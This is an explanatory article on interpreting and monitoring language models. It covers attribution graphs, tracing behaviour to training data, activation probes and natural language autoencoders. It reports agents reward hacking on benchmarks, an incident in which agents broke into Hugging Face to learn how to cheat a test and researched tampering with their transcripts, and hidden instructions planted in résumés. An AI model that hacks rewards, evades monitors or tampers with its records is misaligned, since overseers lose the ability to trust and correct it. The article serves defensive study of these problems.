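The unreliable-worker feature has an activation of 2 because its only incoming edge is 2.0. The preference for "No" is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0. All of it traces back to the career gap, and 60% passes through the unreliable-worker feature. If this is right, the model treats the gap as a sign of poor character and not only as missing experience, which the company would probably find harder to defend.

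Now suppose the transcoders missed something, and an error term adds another 1.0 to the preference for "No". The error term then accounts for a quarter of the new total of 4.0, and the auditor cannot trace that quarter any further back because error terms have no incoming edges.

The graph also predicts that the preference for "No" should fall by 1.8 if the auditor sets the unreliable-worker feature to zero. The auditor has to test this in the original model, because the graph already describes the replacement model's arithmetic. A fall of 1.6 would support the graph, while a fall of 0.2 would suggest that the original model reaches "No" in some other way.

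Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then combine nodes that play the same role. In a graph of how the 18-layer model abbreviates "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the first letter mattered. They merge nodes by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

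The best-known example comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph had a path from Dallas through features for Texas. The path was only a hypothesis until the researchers intervened, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

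Interventions can also produce results that are harder to interpret. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have made the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

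### How much do the graphs explain?

Examples like these are not typical. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The company has many résumés, and a résumé is usually several hundred words long.

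Error terms account for a large share of what is missing. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began in error terms. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% led back to the prompt. Error terms can make up a much larger share of the graph on unusual inputs. When someone asked Claude for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could not trace why the model refused, though a safety auditor would especially want to understand disguised requests like this one.

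Freezing the attention patterns creates another problem, because the graph then leaves out how the model chose where to attend. When Claude correctly answered B, for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the B came from that option's label but not how Claude had picked the option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless. The résumé model might have the same problem if an attention head compares the end of one job with the start of the next. The graph would show that the dates mattered but not why the model had connected them.

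Graphs also leave out inactive features unless a researcher adds them, even when their inactivity helps explain an answer. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a famous name. Similarly, a career gap might lower a résumé's score by suppressing a feature for dependable workers. Researchers can look for suppressed features by comparing two similar prompts, as the auditor compared résumés with and without a gap.

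### Tests of faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs match the original model by comparing the predicted influence of one feature on another with the actual effect of removing the first feature. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.72 out of a maximum of 1, so the graphs ranked influences fairly well. They were worse at predicting the sizes of effects. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the adjusted replacement model were reasonably similar to those in the original, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

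The checks on individual graphs were also rather lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often reversing their activations instead of removing them, and tried different layers until they found the one with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of features matters but is weak evidence for the exact numbers on the edges.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a more basic objection. Researchers consider a transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can have the same outputs. A function that adds 1 twice returns the same answers as `adder2`, but a programmer who studied that function would be wrong about how `adder2` works. Interventions reduce this problem because researchers read the result from the original model, but the features they change still come from the transcoder, so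 the check is not entirely independent.

Evidence from other groups is encouraging but limited. *DifFRACT* (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model, and removed features one at a time from the original model. The graphs predicted the effects about as well as Anthropic's had for language models, although the tests were not identical. The 86 graphs also came from the paper's own case studies, so they may have worked better than a random selection would.

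A graph small enough to understand may also leave out much of what produced the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that in an earlier method for building circuits from features, the circuits researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. A score of 1 would mean the circuit alone could do the task as well as the full model. An auditor using such a graph should therefore check how much of the decision it accounts for.

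Circuit-tracing tools have become much easier to get. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs of popular open-weight models and a website for exploring the graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also processes images. Interpreting the graphs has not become easier as quickly. In the vision-language study, human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph.

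### Which change introduced the fault?

A programmer who knows that the hospital's report worked in January and fails in April can look for the responsible change without understanding the failure. Version-control software such as Git keeps every version of the source code. The programmer tests the version halfway between the working and failing ones, then repeats this on the half that must contain the change until only one change is left. With 1,000 changes, this takes about ten tests.

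Training data is the closest thing a network has to a history of changes, but the halving trick doesn't work well on it because thousands of examples may each contribute a tiny effect to one habit. Testing an example directly means retraining the model without it, which takes far too much compute to repeat for every example.

Researchers use methods such as influence functions to estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. In *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI describes how the team added up these estimates to see which kinds of documents had shaped how a model reasons about people's beliefs and emotions.

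An influential training record may result from a mistake. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool that starts with a bad prediction, finds the most influential training records and follows them back to the program that prepared them. If that program had misread dates as the hospital's did, it could have given thousands of past employees career gaps they never had. Correcting the program would be better than deleting the records one by one.

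### Goodfire's study of Ai2's data

The most detailed recent attempt to debug training data used Ai2's Olmo models. After a model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it on sample conversations and then on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2 published its roughly 260,000 pairs, called Dolci, along with the model from before and after this training.

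Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in the Goodfire study *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses before training on them. They ran both responses in each pair through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in each. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it appears only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

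Suppose 100 pairs involve crime stories, and a feature for refusing appears only in the preferred response in 5 of them and only in the rejected response in 45. The feature's average is (5 − 45) / 100 = −0.40. If its average for all other pairs is −0.05, the difference is −0.35. Training on these pairs should make the model less willing to refuse requests for crime stories in particular.

Bhalla and colleagues made such calculations for groups of related features, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, and compared its responses before and after. For patterns across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). For behaviour in response to specific kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. The results are impressive, but the researchers tested the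 model on prompts from Dolci, and unfamiliar prompts would have been a harder test. They also measured the changes with the same autoencoder that made the predictions.

The most serious prediction was that preference training would weaken the model's safeguards. It did: trained models complied with more harmful requests, even though their general abilities improved. *Where do LLM values come from*, a separate analysis of an Olmo model, also found that preference training made the model less safe, after training on sample conversations had made it safer.

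After training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a model tried to help with a request it had previously refused. The user had asked, supposedly for a thriller, how a character had made a handgun fully automatic. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* attributes the change to particular training examples, many of which used fiction as an excuse. In one, the user tells the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

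Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies, including removing the suspect pairs. The one that worked most consistently, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, was reward shaping:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

Suppose a response that complies with a harmful request has a reward of 2 and a compliance score of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a compliance score of 0. If λ is 0.2, the first response's reward falls to 1.4, which is still higher than the refusal's. If λ is 0.5, it falls to 0.5, and training favours the refusal instead. A large enough λ can therefore reverse the preference the model learns from a pair, whereas removing the pair can only stop the model learning from it.

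With this change, the models generally refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, but they lost some general ability. Goodfire's announcement describes a performance gain similar to that of ordinary training, without the loss of safety. The paper more cautiously reports that the models kept much of the gain, and that the amount depended on λ. Goodfire sells a product based on this research, so the paper is probably more reliable. In a separate experiment that made a model more playful, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to λ.

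Goodfire's earlier *Probe-based data attribution* reports clearer numbers for editing the data. Removing the suspect pairs and retraining OLMo 2 7B reduced its compliance with harmful requests by 63% without harming its general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it by 78%. Many of the labels had apparently been reversed, an error much like an ordinary programming mistake.

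Other behaviours were harder to fix. Preference training made the model invent web links on sensitive topics, flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics, and write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Finding the last of these demonstrates the method well, because nobody would have thought to test for it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct four such narrow behaviours, but only the invented links showed a statistically significant decrease, and it was partial. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the fan fiction from increasing. The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in the sample conversations from the previous stage of training.

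*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a study of OLMo 3 7B, suggests this is common. Many broad behaviours reappeared even when the model trained only on narrow material such as coding examples. The study tentatively attributes these behaviours to training that shifts the model into acting like an assistant, rather than to a few bad examples. Refusal was the main exception, so Goodfire's greatest success may have come on one of the easiest behaviours to trace.

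### Reading a graph and reading a list

A person reading an attribution graph has to know what a feature is, why some nodes are error terms and what freezing the attention patterns leaves out. They also have to judge whether a group of features belongs together. Even experts make mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at sample texts, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct this because arithmetic has a limited number of cases to check, unlike opinions about job applicants.

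Training examples are much easier to read. If the résumé model's developer had trained it on pairs of hiring recommendations, a recruiter could read 50 of them and notice that the preferred responses repeatedly described parents who had taken time off as uncommitted. The recruiter might spot this sooner than an engineer. Goodfire's public viewer for Dolci shows statistics such as effect sizes alongside the examples, but a reader can understand the responses without them.

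It is harder to tell whether the examples caused the behaviour. A list of 50 offensive pairs looks like an explanation even if the model would have behaved the same way without them, as happened with the fan fiction. To find out, an engineer has to remove or correct the pairs, retrain the model and repeat the recruiter's test with the 200 résumés. That requires computing power and the training data, which most developers keep private even when they publish the weights.

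## Can a deployed model be monitored from the inside?

The recruiter's test with 200 résumés checks for a fault that somebody already suspects. Software in daily use also develops faults that nobody suspects, so companies monitor it while it runs. They can monitor a language model by reading its inputs and answers, and also its activations, which may contain evidence that the text lacks.

### Logs, metrics and events

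A log is a list of messages that a program writes as it works, such as `02:14 eye clinic: average wait 12 minutes`. Logs are easy to read but hard to summarise when there are millions of lines. A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as how many reports the program finishes each night. Metrics take little space because the system keeps only the totals, but an engineer can't later break a total down by clinic. A wide event records one piece of work with many details, sometimes hundreds.

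Suppose the hospital's program misreads most of the dates from the new clinic software but keeps a few visits that staff entered by hand. It no longer crashes, and it prints averages that look normal. The wide events for that night might include these details:

| Clinic | Clinic software | Visits read | Visits kept | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 5.0 | 31 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Skin | 5.0 | 27 | 2 | 19 minutes |
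| Heart | 4.8 | 44 | 44 | 23 minutes |

An alert is a rule that somebody writes in advance, such as "notify the engineer on duty if the report fails". That rule wouldn't have triggered here because the report didn't fail. A rule that compared visits kept with visits read would have worked, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

An open-ended query starts from a surprise instead. If a nurse mentions that the averages look odd, an engineer can sort the events by the share of visits kept, group them by software version, and see that both clinics with version 5.0 lost nearly all their visits. The engineer can ask this unplanned question because the events happen to record both the share of visits kept and the software version. The claim that observability lets newcomers diagnose failures is based on this ability to ask unplanned questions.

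### DTrace

Events contain only what programmers decided to record. Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004), in *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems*, described a tool called DTrace, developed at Sun Microsystems, which adds new measurements to software while people are using it. An engineer could count how many of one clinic's visits the hospital's program discards with a short script:

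```
pid$target::discard_visit:entry
/arg0 == 7/
{
    @["discarded"] = count();
}
```

The first line names the place to measure, the start of the function `discard_visit`. The condition between the slashes limits the measurement to clinic number 7. The part in braces adds one to a running count.

On x86 processors, DTrace turns on a measurement much as a debugger sets a breakpoint, but it runs the script's action and lets the program continue immediately. While a measurement is off, the program's original instruction is in place, so the measurement doesn't slow the program. DTrace could therefore offer about 30,000 measurement points in the operating system's core, even on small machines. The Linux Trace Toolkit, an earlier tool, had about 45, and each slowed the system slightly even when off.

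Engineers also needed to know that a badly written script would not bring down a working system. DTrace scripts can't contain loops, so they can't run forever. If a script divides by zero, DTrace abandons that action and reports an error. When records arrive faster than DTrace can store them, it drops some and counts them, so the engineer knows the data are incomplete.

The engineer still has to know that `discard_visit` exists and what it does. Cantrill and colleagues acknowledge that using such measurement points well requires familiarity with the code, so DTrace also lets programmers add points with meaningful names. Researchers can attach hooks almost anywhere in a neural network, but those places rarely have meaningful names.

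### Training a probe

DTrace's developers called their measurement points "probes", but in interpretability a probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method of collecting labelled examples and fitting a logistic regression to the activations at one layer.

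Suppose some applicants hide instructions in their résumés, in white text on a white background, telling the model to recommend them. The company collects 1,000 résumés with such instructions and 1,000 without, runs them all through the model, and saves the activations. The probe has one weight for each activation and a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

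If there were only three activations, 0.5, 2 and −1, with weights of 1, 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant of −1.5, the score would be 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability for résumés with hidden instructions and lower it for the rest. The company then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alert.

What the probe learns depends heavily on its training examples. If none of the ordinary résumés mentions AI, it may learn to flag every résumé that does, including one from a security engineer who tested chatbots for hidden instructions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble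 attacks, such as questions about how a well-known past breach worked.

### From tokens to a verdict

A probe can produce a score for every token, but the company needs one verdict for each résumé. Suppose ten of a résumé's 1,000 tokens are a hidden instruction, and the probe scores those ten at 5 each and the others at −2. The average is (10 × 5 − 990 × 2) / 1,000 = −1.93, so the company would miss the instruction. If the software instead averages the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, it gets 5 and raises an alert.

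Relying on the highest scores has the opposite problem of false alarms, because a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident. Kramár and colleagues tested both effects on very long prompts that consisted mostly of ordinary code. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. The version they selected, which uses the highest weighted average over ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much computation.

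Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used a probe with a small memory that it updates at each token, so that the score reflects what came earlier in the conversation. They also labelled chunks of each conversation separately. With a single label for the whole conversation, the probe would learn to classify the model's refusal of a harmful request as harmful too.

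### The cost of a probe

A probe adds little computation because the model already has to compute its activations to produce an answer. For each token, a linear probe on one layer of Kimi K3 would multiply each of 7,168 activations by one weight, whereas the model uses about 104 billion weights. A second model of the same size would repeat nearly all of that work to read the text. Practical probes are usually larger, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job. In *MCAIR* (2026), a probe was also much faster, taking 0.12–0.18 milliseconds to score the activations once the software had captured them, while a language model took one to three seconds to judge the text.

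Capturing activations on a busy server takes some engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that can run a probe either inline or alongside the model. An inline probe can stop the response before the next token, but the model has to wait for it, so the operator must decide whether the response should continue or stop when the probe breaks or takes too long. A probe running alongside the model doesn't keep the user waiting, but its warning may come too late. The engineer using DTrace to count discarded visits doesn't face this choice, because the script only observes.

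### Probes for Gemini and Beam

Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, drawing on the results from Kramár and colleagues. They compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each request and judged whether it was an attack:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
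| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple attacks but much worse on harder ones. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The combined system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends the remaining cases to Gemini. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave the lowest error rate, although the uncertainty was large enough that the ranking could change. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't do much to stop attackers who keep adapting.

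Alfano and colleagues report stronger results for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They trained their probe on more than a million labelled chunks from conversations in which a model used tools, many of them produced by an automated attacker. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text, with both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless conversations. In replays of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, the server produced 0.6% less text.

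These numbers are impressive, but a language model labeled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned that model's labeling patterns. The attackers in the replay also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the test.

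Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. This figure covers behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests or copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem independently, which is much milder than breaking into another company.

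Goodfire looked for an internal sign of reward hacking by computing a direction from simple code examples, a method researchers often use for steering. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a few programming tricks.

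Goodfire reports that probes for this signal caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked on tasks well beyond their training data. Goodfire has a commercial interest, so an independent test would be valuable. The probes might also raise false alarms. The internet passages activate the same direction although their writers were only describing cheating, so an agent that honestly reports a loophole might activate it too.

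A developer could use such a probe to pause an attempt in progress, or to find and fix tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Using it to penalise the model is riskier, because training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

Ordinary training can also change the activations that a probe depends on. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any model-generated examples of hacking. The unchanged monitor still detected hacking after further training had made it more common. This is encouraging, but a company would have to repeat the check on its own model after every update.

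### Is it enough to read the text?

A simpler monitor might have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. That system wasn't running at the time, so the incident supports turning monitors on more than it supports reading activations in particular.

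But the agents had also researched how to alter their own transcripts. Henry notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Models also seem to be putting less of their reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Both developments make activations more valuable as a second source of evidence, although nobody has shown that reading activations would have caught the break-in sooner.

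### A million requests

Like searches based on neuron descriptions, alerts from a good probe can be mostly wrong if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's model processes one million résumés, of which 100 contain hidden instructions. The probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden instruction | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
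| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, or about one in 112. At three minutes each, checking them all takes about 500 hours. For half of the alerts to be right, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

The same probe would work very well for a common behaviour. If 500 of 1,000 attempts at a task involved reward hacking, it would flag 450 of them and only five of the other 500, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. It is therefore much easier to use Goodfire's probes during training, where hacking is frequent, than to use a probe to find attacks among ordinary users.

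A second check can make rare behaviours easier to monitor. Suppose a language model reads the 10,089 flagged résumés, recognises 95% of the real hidden instructions and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are right. This optimistically assumes that the language model isn't especially likely to misjudge the same résumés as the probe, but a security engineer's résumé could mislead both. Kramár and colleagues also adjusted for rarity by giving a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

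Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on how rare bad cases are, so a company can't predict from the AUC alone how many alerts it will get. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to two other problems in earlier research. A detector with an AUC of 0.998 was not necessarily recognising malicious content, and acting on warnings from another, with an AUC of 0.94, could make an agent less successful at its task.

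### The person on duty

An alert that gives only a probability of 73% would be nearly useless to a recruiter. In this example it would also be misleading, because fewer than 1% of the alerts are right. A sentence such as "last month, one in 112 of these alerts was a real hidden instruction" would help the recruiter more.

The alert should also show the passage where the score rose, a plain description of what the probe looks for, and a few harmless résumés that set it off in the past. The recruiter would then quickly recognise the security engineer's résumé. They also need to know what they are allowed to do, such as hold the application or ask an engineer to look at it. Finally, they need a way to record their verdict so the company can update the track record.

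The recruiter can confirm a hidden instruction without relying on the probe, by selecting all the text in the résumé or by deleting the suspicious passage and running the model again. Other alerts are harder to confirm. If a probe for deception flags an answer that looks honest, the recruiter may have no evidence except the score, and should pass the alert to a specialist.

Checking alerts doesn't reveal what the probe missed. In the example, ten of the 989,911 unflagged résumés contain hidden instructions, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. The company can learn more by regularly submitting test résumés with hidden instructions, which a recruiter could write, and counting how many the probe catches.

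### Queries that nobody planned

A probe for hidden instructions would never reveal that the model penalises career gaps because, like any alert, it covers only the failure someone designed it to detect. Investigators can search a model's text records for unexpected problems, but this can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help it analyse the Hugging Face incident, whose records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

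Sparse autoencoders could provide the named details for an open-ended query, but they would provide far too many. A dictionary that uses 128 features per token would produce 128,000 feature activations for a 1,000-token résumé, and many would only mark punctuation or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduced this to 128 for a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or one response from the model. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a turn and trained the autoencoder to rebuild that average:

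*x̄* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Averaging over the tokens in a message mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token, while preserving the topic, the tone and other properties of the whole message. The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for about 1.6 million turns of chatbot conversation.

In one example, a chatbot states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when it is 88. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged autoencoder had a feature for wrong answers to this type of puzzle. The researchers chose this example by hand to illustrate the difference, but they also ran a broader comparison.

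Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a comparison of turn-averaged features with ordinary ones, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Sonnet chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to use the features to pick out one turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the text. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

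Each résumé could be logged as one wide event, a row with these features as columns. Suppose an analyst takes 10,000 résumés from people with similar experience and finds a feature labelled "explains time away from work". It is active on 800 of them, and the model recommended interviews for 12% of those applicants but 30% of the rest. Nobody had to suspect career gaps beforehand to find this difference. A recruiter could read the label and some of the résumés, and would know better than most engineers whether the difference was justified.

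The analyst would also find many meaningless differences. About 1,600 of the 32,768 features could pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. The recruiter should therefore treat the result as a suspicion and test it by removing the gaps from the résumés and running the model again.

Averaging also hides short passages. A ten-token instruction in a 1,000-token résumé contributes only 1% of the average, so it could disappear as it did with the simplest probe. Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors may suit such passages better, and an investigator can start using them as soon as a new question comes up.

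## Can a tool explain a network's internal state in plain language?

To find out why a model rejected an applicant, an investigator using any of the tools described so far has to choose which features, neurons or training examples to examine. Programmers face a similar choice when they decide where to set a breakpoint, and Ko and Myers (2008) report in *Debugging Reinvented* that developers' first guesses about the cause of a failure were wrong almost 90% of the time. Ko and Myers built a tool that lets programmers ask why something happened instead of guessing the cause. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do something related for language models by describing in a few English sentences what a model represents at a given moment.

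### The Whyline

In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2004) describe how one person used their tool, the Whyline, to debug a Pac-Man game she was making in Alice, a simple environment for programming animated 3D worlds. Pac should have shrunk when a ghost touched him, but he didn't. She pressed a "why" button and chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" from a menu. The Whyline showed her the condition that had stopped the resizing code from running and the earlier event that had caused it. Pac had eaten the big dot, so the game was doing what she had programmed it to do.

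The Whyline could answer questions about a program because it recorded the values the program set and used as it ran. For a "why did" question, it worked backwards from an event through the values and conditions that led to it. For a "why didn't" question, it found the code that could have produced the missing event and showed what kept that code from running. The hospital's programmer could ask why `count` was 0 and reach the line that discards visits, then ask why the month was 3 and reach the line that misreads the date.

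Four people made the Pac-Man game without the Whyline, and five others made it with the Whyline in a later study. In 90 minutes, those with the tool completed an average of 3.2 of the six tasks, and those without it completed 2.25. In six cases, someone in each group had the same bug, and finding its cause took 7.8 times as long on average without the Whyline. Users found the tool helpful for 19 of their 24 questions. The 7.8 figure is very uncertain, though, because the groups were tiny and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions.

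*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) reports a more convincing experiment with a version for Java, a language that many professionals use. Twenty master's students in software engineering had 30 minutes for each of two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline, and half used a breakpoint debugger with an otherwise identical interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first problem, compared with three of the others, and they took about half as long. Four Whyline users but none of the others solved the harder second problem. These differences are much larger than those Parnin and Orso found for ranked lists of suspicious lines, perhaps because each step of a Whyline answer shows how one event led to another. However, neither group could test ideas by editing the program, as programmers commonly do, so the experiment may exaggerate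 the advantage.

In a study that used a 500-line painting program, novices with the Whyline were about twice as fast as experts without it. A related tool called Crystal let users ask questions about everyday applications, and they completed 30% more tasks, 20% faster.

Every link in a Whyline answer corresponded to something in the program, such as a value it used or a branch it took. Users could still pick an unhelpful question. The tool also often led them to the faulty function without clarifying what was wrong with it, because it had no information about what the program was supposed to do. But its answers contained no invented causes, and a tool that explains a neural network in English should meet the same standard.

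### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites an activation as English text instead of a list of feature strengths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study.

One copy, the verbaliser, turns the activation into text. The activation is the vector for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. They replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets describing it.

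The other copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that the original activation came from. It reads the description without seeing the activation, and a final grid of weights converts its result into a vector. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*, with activations scaled to a length of 1:

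loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A system that ignored the text and always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect system would score 1. If the average squared distance between activations and their mean is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

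Plain copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers begin with a "warm start". They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there as it predicts the next words. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain about 0.3–0.4 of the variance. Claude Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations, and the verbaliser first learns to write plausible guesses.

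Next, the researchers train both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through small adjustments to its weights. The verbaliser affects the loss only through its choice of words, so it learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Suppose it writes three descriptions of an activation from a résumé. "Work history with a missing year" leads to a loss of 0.12, "a list of dates" to 0.20, and "a recipe" to 0.60. Training then makes descriptions like the first more likely and those like the last less likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. By the end of training, the variance explained is 0.6–0.8.

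The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle learn to use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

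The verbaliser writes a description, or readout, of about 500 tokens for each activation, so a full set for a 1,000-token résumé would be half a million tokens long. In practice, researchers read the descriptions for only some of the tokens.

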